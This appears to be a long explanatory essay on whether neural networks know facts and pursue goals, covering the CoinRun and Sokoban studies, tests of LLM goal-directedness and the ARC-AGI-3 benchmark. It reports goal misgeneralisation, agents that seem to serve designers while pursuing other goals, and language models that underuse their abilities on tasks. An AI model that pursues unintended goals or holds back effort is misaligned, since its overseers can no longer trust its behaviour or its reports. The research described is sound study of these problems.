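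A model might also describe itself as bold because it tends to give flattering self-descriptions, so the researchers also trained models on the safer options. Those models described themselves as cautious, and the original model's answers fell in between. Across models with different training, those that took more risks also tended to describe themselves as taking more risks.

The model may have worked out a fact about itself, but there is a simpler explanation. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), by Wang, Engels and colleagues, finds that fine-tuning of this kind often does little more than add one fixed list of numbers to the network's activity, which pushes it towards a general idea. A push towards boldness would affect both how the model chooses and how it describes itself, so the description would be accurate without being based on the choices. Even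 so, training on one task changed the answers in another, which the orbit network's training largely failed to do.

### Whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001), in an article called *Knowing How*, argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They start from grammar. To know where to park is to know, of some place, that one can park there, and to know whom to ask is to know, of some person, that one can ask them. They see no reason to treat "how" differently. On their view, someone knows how to ride a bicycle if, for some way *w* of riding one,

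she knows that *w* is a way for her to ride a bicycle,

and she thinks of *w* practically, as a rider does. Someone who has only read a description of balancing thinks of *w* differently and so doesn't know how.

Ryle had objected that if intelligent action required considering a fact first, considering that fact intelligently would require considering another first, and so on without end. Stanley and Williamson reply that people can act on a fact without considering it. They borrow the philosopher Carl Ginet's example of someone who turns a doorknob and pushes, using the knowledge that this opens the door without putting it into words.

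The orbit network can predict orbits but can't apply Newton's law. It need not be a counterexample to Stanley and Williamson's view, because they don't require knowledge of Newton's law, only knowledge that some method is a way to predict orbits. Kepler, too, knew how to predict orbits without knowing Newton's law. The fact they require may be one that the network can use only when it predicts.

Such a fact would be of very little use elsewhere, which is a difficulty for them because people usually expect someone who knows a fact to be able to use it for more than one purpose. If a network's supposed knowledge that *w* is a way to predict orbits shows up only in predicting orbits, calling it knowledge of a fact adds nothing to saying that the network predicts them well. The experiments don't refute the view, but they make it less informative about machines than about riders, who can usually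 at least recognise their own method when they see someone else use it.

Piccinini and Hetherington, in *Knowing That as Knowing How*, argue for the reverse, that knowing a fact is a kind of knowing how. To know that the bridge is closed is to know how to represent its being closed, how to base that representation on the bridge itself, how to keep a trace of it and how to use it to guide action when needed. They draw on evidence from neuroscience that brains build internal models of the body and the world and use them to control behaviour, which they regard as exercising know-how. If they are right, an animal knows the facts it does because it has such skills.

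On their account, a representation must do more than correlate with what it represents. It must belong to a system of internal states whose relations mirror those among the things they stand for. Signals from those things can activate it, but it can also be active in their absence, as in memory, and it guides action because of these features. A probe that reads the force from the orbit network gives evidence that the network's internal states correlate with the force, but not that they guide what the network does.

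This account handles the reversed facts rather well. Given Barrington's name, GPT-3 could identify her film in many wordings, but given the film, it could not name Barrington. If knowing a fact is a bundle of abilities, a learner can have some of them and lack others, and we don't need to decide whether GPT-3 "really" knew who directed the film. Someone who thinks that knowing a fact is all or nothing has to say either that GPT-3 did not know, despite its correct answers, or that it knew but could not retrieve the fact. The second answer is reasonable for a person with a name on the tip of her tongue, but it is harder to defend for GPT-3, which gave the right name no more probability than a random one.

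Piccinini and Hetherington also separate implicit from explicit knowledge. Knowledge is explicit if its owner can easily put it into words, which they explain as knowing how to move between an internal model and language. The models that named City 50337 apparently did something similar, since they learned numbers and answered with a country. But Piccinini and Hetherington discuss the basic knowledge that most animals have, and leave scientific theories for later. They also hold that brains get the content of their representations through evolution or by interacting with the world and receiving constant feedback from it. A model trained on written distances has never interacted with Paris, so Piccinini and Hetherington could consistently deny that its internal states are about the city in the way a resident's are.

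### Knowledge with a rationale

In *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, Gillies draws a different distinction. He grants that deep networks know how to do things, and contrasts this with what he calls knowledge with a rationale, which is knowledge that a well-tested theory explains. His main example comes from Leibniz. The Greeks and Romans had always observed that day turns to night and back within twenty-four hours, but this rule fails near the poles, as Europeans found when they visited Nova Zembla, in the Arctic.

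More observations from Rome would not have revealed the error. A theory of how the Earth turns explains both why the rule holds in Rome and why it fails in the far north. Tides, pendulums and projectiles provide evidence for Newton's theory, and because the corrected rule follows from that theory, they also support the rule. Gillies calls this indirect confirmation.

He argues that networks can't, in general, provide such knowledge. Like the Romans, they learn by generalising from examples, and the result is a mass of weights that people cannot understand. Giving a rationale for those weights would require connecting them to the rest of human knowledge, which nobody can do with something unintelligible. Lavagnoli Gonzalez, in *Knowing How in the Age of Machines*, suggests that this opacity does not rule out knowing how in Ryle's sense.

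The orbit study fits Gillies's view closely. The network was trained on ten million solar systems and predicted new ones almost perfectly, but it had not learned a law that carried over to forces. However, the study does not support his reason, because opacity was not the main problem. A network could be fully readable and still contain only ellipses. By contrast, researchers have worked out the clock-arithmetic network's method in detail and can prove that it gives the right answers. Gillies allows for such special cases.

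It also matters who has the rationale. If researchers extract a law from a network and test it on tides, they gain knowledge with a rationale, but the network does not change. A language model can write out an argument for its answer that people can check. That argument may give them a good rationale even if, like the written steps in the addition experiments, it had little to do with how the model got its answer. The models that named City 50337 were often right about the city, but they gave no argument, and in the test they could not show which distances ruled out Brussels.

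Gillies accepts one qualification from the philosopher Emily Sullivan, that people can understand the data a network learned from even if nobody understands the network itself. Sullivan discusses Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from medical records. It was surprisingly poor at predicting uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a patient's having been tested was little evidence that the patient would develop it. Its developers could therefore suspect, without examining the network's weights, that for other diseases it relied partly on doctors' decisions to order a test rather than on signs of the disease itself.

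The researchers generated the orbit network's data from Newton's laws, so they understand the data thoroughly. This gives them good reason to trust the network's predictions for ordinary solar systems, and it lets them say in advance where to be careful. For example, the simulations ignored the pull of planets on one another. Newton's law covers that pull, but the network has no examples of it, so the researchers have no such reason to trust its predictions for two large planets that pass close together.

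## CoinRun and Sokoban: whether a trained skill serves a goal, and which one

The orbit network predicts a planet's position but has no influence on it. A network that plays a video game does affect what happens next, so we can ask whether it uses what it has learned to reach a goal, as psychologists asked about rats in a maze.

Researchers usually train such a network, called an agent, by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, a program gives it a numerical reward for certain results, and training adjusts its weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

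### A coin that was always in the same place

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple game, to test how well agents cope with new levels. The player's character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching the obstacles in between, which kill it. The only reward is for collecting the coin, and the level ends when the character collects it, dies or has taken 1,000 steps. A program generates the levels, so researchers can always test agents on levels they weren't trained on.

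Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test, they put the coin anywhere the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the skill carries over to the new situation but the agent uses it to reach the wrong place.

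*CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, reports that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A character that runs from one end of a level to the other will bump into many coins by accident, so this figure doesn't show that the agent was trying to get the coin. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In some of the roughly 41% of levels where the trained agent missed the coin, the character probably died or got stuck, but in others it ran past the coin.

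Collecting the coin and reaching the right-hand end are different goals, but in every training level the character achieved both at the same moment. Rewarding the agent for reaching the end instead would have produced the same rewards for the same moves. The rewards therefore didn't favour either goal, and the result depended on which was easier for this kind of network to learn. Kripke's pupil was in a similar position, since plus and quus give the same answer for every sum she has done. More held-out levels from the same generator would not have shown which goal the agent had learned, because the coin is at the end in those too.

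A third possibility is that the agent was heading for the wall behind the coin, so Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. "Move right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

### Moving the coin during training

A little variety in training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably in the test. An agent that simply ran right would have lost very little in such training. If it missed about 45% of the moved coins, as the baseline agent in the 2023 replication did, it would have lost

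0.02 × 0.45 = 0.009

of its rewards, or less than one coin in a hundred levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, found that the coin does not even have to appear all over the level. An agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth could find them anywhere.

Variety in training does not always work so quickly. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner, and these agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

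In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice would be an error in navigating the maze. This is Goodman's problem again, because the gem shares the original reward's color, the red line shares its shape, and training did not determine which of these matters.

Another game comes closer to the devaluation experiments with rats. The agent collects keys and spends one to open each chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were worthless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though this delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures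 of collected keys displayed in a corner of the screen.

The agent could see all the keys and chests, so it was not missing information. It may have come to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself, or the sight of a key may have triggered a habit of approaching it. It may also never have learned to compare the number of keys with the number of chests, because its training never required it.

### Boxes that cannot be pulled back

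Sokoban is a puzzle in which a character pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The character cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the level is lost. A player does much better by working out where a push will lead before making it.

Computer scientists used to expect that an agent would need special components to plan in a game like Sokoban, such as a model of the game's rules and a program that searches through possible moves. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network with neither. It had three layers with memory and passed each position through them three times before moving. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for getting a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 points for each step.

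After a billion steps of training, the Sokoban agent solved 99% of held-out levels, while the next best network solved 96%. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. It also solved about 5% more of a set of medium-difficulty levels when the researchers gave it extra time by making the character stand still for up to ten steps at the start. They had chosen these levels because a weaker agent failed each one ten times in a row.

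Guez and colleagues took a behaviourist view of planning. They proposed that an agent that plans effectively should generalise widely, learn from fairly little data and make good use of extra time. The benefit from extra time is the most informative of these signs, because a lookup table gives the same answer however much time it has. But this benefit does not show what the network does with the time.

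### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent of the same design and examined its internal workings. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

The researchers began with linear probes, like those that read the board in Othello-GPT. Each layer of the Sokoban network has 32 numbers for every square of the grid. One probe used these numbers to predict whether the character would later step onto the square, and from which side. Another used them to predict whether the character would push a box off the square, and in which direction. The answers depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could determine them only after it had finished the level.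 These probes did far better than probes given the board itself.

Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes develop over several rounds of computation, some growing forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In one level, the arrows first traced an obvious but impossible route, then changed to a longer one that worked.

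When Bush and colleagues made the character stand still for five steps, the network ran for 15 more rounds, and the arrows predicted the character's later moves better as the rounds went on. They also compared versions of the agent saved at different points in training, and found that versions whose arrows matched their later moves more closely tended to solve more additional levels when given extra time before moving.

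To test whether the agent acts on these routes, the researchers built levels with both a short and a long route to the same result. Without intervention, the agent took the short one. The researchers then added probe directions to the agent's activations, as Nanda and colleagues had done with Othello-GPT. They added the direction for "never" at squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate arrow at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried directions from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

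| Layer changed | Character takes long route: trained probe | Untrained probe | Box takes long route: trained probe | Untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely among the untrained probes, but the average difference was large, especially in the last layer.

The interventions are much better evidence than the agent's 99% score that it uses foreseen consequences. An agent could score well by responding to each position with a move that has usually worked in similar positions, without any information about where the box will be ten moves later. The probes don't settle the question either, because a chain of habits can be predictable, and the network might contain a forecast of its own behaviour that it never uses. The interventions rule out an unused forecast,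 because when the researchers changed the forecast, the agent made a different series of moves and still finished the level.

The evidence is weakest on whether the agent evaluates its plans, which Bush and colleagues support mainly with examples of plans that changed. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) adds to this evidence by describing part of the mechanism. They found that some of the network's weights encode how each action changes a position, which is part of a model of the game. The network uses these weights to extend a route square by square. At an obstacle, negative values spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, which lets the network switch to an alternative.

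The agent learned all this through a model-free method, which gave it no explicit model of the game. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes how researchers have represented goal-directed control in the brain as model-based and habit as model-free. The Sokoban agent shows that we can't infer from model-free training that an agent acts out of habit, because a network may learn to predict consequences even if nobody built that ability into it.

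The benefit of extra time can also change during training. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) trained another agent of this kind and found that the benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps. It then grew for hard levels but shrank for medium ones, perhaps because the agent no longer needed extra time to solve them.

### How to make a reward worthless for a network

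The evidence from Sokoban bears on Dickinson's belief condition but not his desire condition, since it doesn't show that the agent pushes boxes because of the result's current value. Testing that would require making the result less valuable to the agent, as spoiling the food did for the rats.

A network with fixed weights may have no way to detect that a reward has lost its value. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) points out that a language model's reply depends only on its weights, its input text and chance, unless someone intervenes inside the model. Something similar holds for game-playing agents. The CoinRun agent sees only the current picture and has no memory. The Sokoban agent remembers earlier positions, but its input doesn't include its rewards. If researchers stopped rewarding either agent and kept its weights fixed, it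 would play exactly as before. This would look like a very strong habit, but the test would be no more informative than testing a rat that had never tasted the spoiled food.

Researchers would therefore have to change the weights, in a setting that does not involve the behaviour they want to test. For CoinRun, they could make three copies of the original agent and train each briefly in a small room. One copy would lose points for touching a coin, another for touching an end wall, and the third for touching an unrelated object. After checking that each copy had learned to avoid what it lost points for touching, they would freeze the weights and start all three at the beginning of ordinary levels. They would count only the part of each run before the coin or the end wall came into view, because after that a copy could simply be avoiding something it saw.

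If the copy with the aversion to coins started running less readily than the third copy, its running depended on the coin. If only the copy with the aversion to walls was more hesitant, the running served to reach the end. If all three ran equally readily, the running would be a habit with respect to both the coin and the wall. The third copy is needed because any further training might make an agent more hesitant. Researchers can compare exact copies of an agent in this way, which they can't do with rats.

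The permeable wall suggests that the agent may be aiming just to move right, rather than to reach the coin or the wall. If so, there is no separate result to devalue. Researchers could penalise moving right, but this would train the agent out of the action itself, like punishing a rat for pressing the lever. Calling "moving right" the agent's goal then adds very little to saying that it moves right.

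A Sokoban test would need an agent trained with red and blue targets of equal value, in levels with more targets than boxes. The researchers would again make copies. In small rooms where a box is one push away from a target, one copy would lose points for pushing it onto red and the other for pushing it onto blue. The researchers would then fix the weights and return both copies to full-sized levels. If the copy trained to avoid red still pushed boxes towards red targets as often as the other copy did, it would be acting from habit. If it instead pushed them to blue targets from the start, it would be taking the result's new value into account.

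It might also push a box toward a red target and stop one push short. This would suggest that it had learned to avoid the last push, the only one it practised in the small room, without connecting this to the earlier pushes. Probes would help distinguish these cases, because researchers could check whether the planned routes led to red or blue before the character moved.

An agent can adapt to some changes without new training because it can see them. Bush and colleagues give examples of levels in which walls appear or disappear during play, and the agent changes its plan in response. So an agent with fixed weights can revise its expectations about what its moves will achieve, even if it can't learn that a result has lost its value. Designers could remove this limit by displaying each target's value on the screen throughout training. But they would have to withhold some combinations of values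 from training, since otherwise the agent might just learn which route goes with which display.

### Language models that don't try their best

Researchers can tell a language model in words how valuable a result is, which removes the difficulty of conveying that information. They can also give it a goal and test how hard it works towards that goal.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. This differs from success, because a model that measures badly but does its best can be fully goal-directed and still fail. It also differs from the definition that psychologists use for rats, since it says nothing about how behaviour changes when the result loses its value. Their measure is

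(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. Choosing at random gives about 15 centimetres on average. If a model measures blocks well enough to reach 17.4 centimetres but its towers average 16.8, it gains 1.8 of a possible 2.4 centimetres over random choice, for a score of 0.75.

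To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested each part of a task separately. In the tower task, every measurement of a block was off by a random amount, typically about a tenth of its height, but the models could measure again. They took many measurements when the whole task was to estimate one block's height, but all of them took significantly fewer when this was only a step towards building a tower. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably take several measurements but took only one per block, which made its towers worse.

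Most of the eight models did not fully use their abilities, especially when a task required gathering information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something fairly stable. Everitt and colleagues tested them in March and April 2025, and companies have since released much stronger models, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

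A low score also does not show that a model lacks goals, because the measure covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that the model's developers may have trained it to give short answers or finish quickly, which can conflict with careful measurement. Similarly, a person who builds a mediocre tower because she wants to get home is no less goal-directed than one who stays late.

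One of their experiments resembles a rough devaluation test. They told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter and there was no reason to bother. It did better when encouraged, though still well below what its abilities allowed, and worse when discouraged. We would expect this behavior from an agent that cared about the value of the result, but also from a model trained on a lot of text about people who stop trying when told their work is pointless.

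Schulz and Scheuber raise this objection to studies that describe language models as anxious or depressed. They suggest that, before the experiment, other models from different developers predict how a person would respond to the same text. If those predictions match the result, the experiment can't distinguish the supposed state from a continuation of familiar text. A better devaluation test would let a language model discover through its own actions, without being told, that an outcome had become worthless.

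### A useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined tests of behaviour with probes. GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model, had to move through a grid of walls to a goal square. It could see the whole grid as text and reasoned before each move.

Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to how well the model did. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of the moves that did not bring it closer to the goal by the best route, 75% went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that its instructions do not always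 override this.

This resembles the behaviour of the agent that collected surplus keys, but the language model had instructions explaining what keys and doors do, and it ignored the useless key in most runs. Its behaviour depends partly on the goal it was given.

The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity. The reconstructions were blurred, with the goal usually within about two squares of its real position. A wrong move may be sensible given a mistaken map, and on average about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Some of these would be right by chance, since on an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal. When the researchers altered the model's activity to move the character or the goal, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, and only at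 certain points in the text. So the evidence that the model acts on this internal map is much weaker than the evidence from Sokoban.

### Whether a goal is more than a useful description

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that ascribing goals is a strategy for predicting behaviour. We assume that something has certain goals and sensible beliefs, and work out what it should do. For Dennett, if this predicts its behaviour reliably, then it has those goals in the only sense that matters. He mentions a programmer who said that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was accurate and useful, although the program contained no explicit rule to that effect.

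Researchers have turned this idea into measurements. Arghal and colleagues describe one by MacDermott and colleagues, which builds on Dennett and rates a goal by how well it predicts what an agent does. Langosco and colleagues use a related comparison. They calculate how likely a path through a grid would be if an agent were pursuing some goal, and how likely it would be if a simple device were reacting to the square in front of it. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, then

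P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)].

A path that led efficiently to where the goal used to be scored 0.9999, so the test still counted pursuing the wrong goal as pursuing a goal. A path that wandered at random unless it crossed a memorised route scored 0.07. The researchers constructed these paths rather than taking them from trained agents. The comparison also depends on how simple the devices are. A lookup table with a stored move for every square could produce the efficient path, and the test would classify the table as an agent.

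Those who want more than a useful description ask for an internal state that represents the goal and affects what the agent does. Arghal and colleagues give two reasons for looking inside the agent. An agent can fail at a task because its map is wrong, even though it is pursuing the goal, and an agent with a different goal may behave as its designers want while that serves its own goal. CoinRun is a simpler example of the second problem, because assuming that the agent wanted the coin predicted its behaviour perfectly until someone moved the coin.

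Someone who agrees with Dennett can reply that a good description must also predict what happens when the coin moves, and that this one didn't. That is fair, but it relies on somebody thinking of the right test, and nobody can try every situation in advance. Examining the network might reveal the problem earlier.

Looking inside the CoinRun network, however, did not reveal a single clear goal. The network has one output that chooses moves and another that estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues found that the estimate was highest near the end of a level and that whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. In the levels with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the character kept running. Training uses the estimate to improve the choice of moves, but the agent does not use it while playing. So the network contained what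 looked like a record of what was valuable, but its actions did not serve it.

The Sokoban agent's planned routes do affect its moves, so they meet the requirement for an internal state much better. But a route is a means to a result, and none of these experiments identified a separate state that represents the value of having a box on a target. The agent may extend routes from targets simply because its weights work that way, much as the chess program brought out its queen.

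Dennett's view seems right about how people can reasonably talk about such systems, and it does not require a system to represent its goal explicitly. Like Newell's definition of knowledge, it is less helpful for telling a goal from a habit. That requires knowing what the behaviour depends on, which an experiment can show even if nobody finds a separate state for the goal. If a Sokoban agent with a new aversion to red targets planned routes to blue ones before its first push, both Dennett's followers and his critics would have good reason to say that it pushed boxes to achieve the result.

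## ARC-AGI-3: learning unfamiliar games without instructions

The Sokoban agent practised for a billion steps, and its designers rewarded it throughout for getting boxes onto targets. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of games that tests whether AI systems can learn to play without such practice or guidance. The ARC Prize Foundation describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

### One game from start to finish

In ls20, one of the 25 games anyone can play online, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and no text. On the start screen of another, ft09, ARC Prize tells players only that they must discover the controls, rules and goal by playing.

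In the game ls20, some keys move a small block through a walled map. Each move shortens a bar on the screen, and when the bar runs out, the player loses one of three lives. A small pattern appears in a corner of the screen and another on the map. When the block crosses a certain tile, the pattern in the corner rotates. Once the two patterns match, the block can enter the one on the map, which ends the level. Later levels add tiles that change the pattern's colour or shape, and objects that refill the bar. The player has to work out all of this, including that matching the patterns is the aim.

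Other games use mouse clicks. ARC Prize explains to developers that the player of such a game is told that clicking is possible, but not which squares respond. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" because they wanted the games to require only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act with a purpose. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

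A language model receives each screen as text. Its prompt in March 2026 stated that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win. This is a kind of instruction, but it gives no hint of what winning involves.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the player takes:

score = (*h*/*a*)²,

where *a* is the player's number of actions and *h* is a human baseline. If the baseline is 20 actions and a model takes 40, it scores 25%. The designers cap *h*/*a* at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the last one has five times the weight of the first. Only actions in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves.

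Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline is roughly the median for those who completed the level. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten finished every level of each game. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average tester scored 48%.

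### Buying skill with practice

The scoring follows Chollet's 2019 distinction between skill at a task and the efficiency of acquiring skills. He argued that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because designers can raise a system's skill as much as they want by building in knowledge or giving it more practice.

In the first level of ls20, a player who presses keys at random wins once in 355 attempts. A program that makes 1,000 random attempts therefore has about a 94% chance of winning at least once. If it stores the winning sequence, it can win every time by repeating it, because the game always responds in the same way. After enough practice, its play would look like an expert's, although it knows nothing about patterns or tiles. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying recordings of human players.

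Counting actions from the first encounter exposes such a program, because its failed attempts count too. One can measure efficiency this way without accepting Chollet's whole theory. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), for example, doubts that intelligence is only efficiency at acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of it.

Chollet also distinguished levels of generalisation. A program with no generalisation handles only situations its designer worked out in advance, such as every position in noughts and crosses. Local generalisation is success on new cases of a familiar task, such as doors like the one the door robot had practised on. A robot with broad generalisation could handle a family of tasks, including problems its designers hadn't foreseen, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation extends to tasks that share only abstract features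 with anything the learner has met before, and Chollet's example was human beings.

He added that a situation should be new to the system's designers as well as to the system, since they can build their own solutions into it. ARC Prize therefore keeps 110 games private and uses 55 of them to test companies' models. It also tries to make the games different from one another. The game designers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Like Freeborn's test for memorising, this measures what two things have in common by how much shorter a joint description is than separate ones.

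### Using a map and making one

*Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) argues that no amount of success with familiar material can replace a test of this kind. Its example has six places, some of them joined by passages, and two systems with the same accurate map and the same method of searching it. Both systems can determine whether any two places are connected and find the shortest route between them, including routes that nobody has asked about before.

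Both systems then receive reports about a different set of passages between the same six places, covering whether each of the fifteen possible passages exists. One system draws a new map from the reports, while the other keeps its old map and reasons from it correctly. Before the reports arrived, the two systems would have given identical answers to every question about the original map, so no test on that map could have revealed which of them could make a new one.

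The example proves only that a system can have one of the two abilities without the other. It doesn't show that any real network resembles the system that keeps its old map, and Wu accepts that other evidence may make it likely that a system has both. Wu also accepts that Othello-GPT uses its internal board to predict moves, but thinks this leaves open whether it could learn another game's rules from examples.

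Wu distinguishes five kinds of ability that evidence can support, and pairs each with a further claim that needs separate evidence. Wu discusses an earlier ARC benchmark, in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few provided pairs of pictures. The last column of this table extends the distinctions to ARC-AGI-3's games.

| Ability the evidence supports | Further claim that needs its own evidence | Does ARC-AGI-3 test the ability? |
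|---|---|---|
| Recognising something in varied forms | Learning a new distinction | Only as a means to winning |
| Applying a rule or map to new questions | Finding the rule or map | Only as a means to winning |
| Learning from a complete description | Learning from examples | No, since players get no description |
| Learning from sufficient observations | Choosing what to observe | Yes |
| Retaining and reusing what it learned | Retaining it for longer or using it more widely | Between levels, but not between games |

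ARC-AGI-3 also tests the further claim in the fourth row, because players have to choose their own observations. Wu shows that choosing observations is a separate ability by comparing two learners that both draw the right conclusion from any sufficient set of facts. Each may ask sixteen questions. One asks about all sixteen possible cases, while the other asks about the same uninformative case sixteen times and learns nothing. A player of ls20 who keeps pushing the block against a wall makes the same mistake.

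### The scores in 2026

The best scores on the private games that ARC Prize uses to test companies' models rose very quickly:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*, the July one from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the last two from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the testers reworded the prompt around the start of June to invite models to carry notes forward, and did not retest the earlier models because of the cost. Some of the rise since March may therefore come from the new prompt, although Opus 4.8 still scored only 1.5%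 with it.

Astra's two scores come from the same model in the same month, and they differ because of the harness. A harness is the software that passes the model each screen, carries out the action the model chooses, and determines how much of the earlier play the model can see. A model with fixed weights remembers a game only through what the harness gives back to it. In March, ARC Prize wrote that its official scores would use no harness. Some program always has to connect the model to the game, so this meant that models would get no special tools or strategies.

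In July, OpenAI objected to how ARC Prize's program handled memory. The program discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character for each of a screen's 4,096 squares, the record can hold at most about 42 screens. The sixth level of vc33, another public game, takes people about 50 actions, so the program could drop the start of a level before the model finished it.

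OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that it can continue. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize later adopted the same approach as an option. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations.

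### Who gets the credit

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the harness accounts for much of Astra's high score, based on the gap between its results in two harnesses. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at its highest reasoning setting in the Standard harness. TNW also objects to news reports, its own included, that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

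The objection to the comparison is right, but the headline goes too far. Wu points out that outside help can supply a finished representation, preserve one the model produced, or do part of the reasoning needed to produce one. The program that replays human games supplies everything, so the credit belongs to the people who played them. The Provider Adapter mainly preserves what the model has already seen and worked out, and it contains no rules of ls20 or any other game. A summary can also help by leaving out what doesn't matter.

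Suppose a woman forgets everything after each move and has only her own notes to go on. If she plays much better once her memory returns, she is still the one who discovered the rules, but she needed her memory to play that well. Likewise, the 99.9% measures how well Astra plays with its memory, and the 62.7% measures how well it plays relying on notes. Human testers kept their memories, so the Provider Adapter is closer to their situation in that respect. ARC Prize has a reason to report the lower score too, since deciding what to write down is part of the problem and every company's model faces it under the same conditions.

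Credit is harder to divide between a model and its harness when people design the harness with particular games in mind. In an early test, researchers who knew three public games built harnesses for them, which ARC Prize then tried on the other public games. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but on BP35 the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The TR87 result shows that the model could read the screens and play well with the right strategy. The BP35 result suggests that some of the strategy came from the researchers and suited only certain games. Strands Agents reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own harness. This self-reported score is good evidence about the model only if the games were new to the people who built the harness.

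### Practice on similar games

A company could train a model on thousands of invented games that resemble those in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize thinks something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks, deliberately or not. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on one of them, the model's written reasoning used the benchmark's colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt had not mentioned the code or the benchmark.

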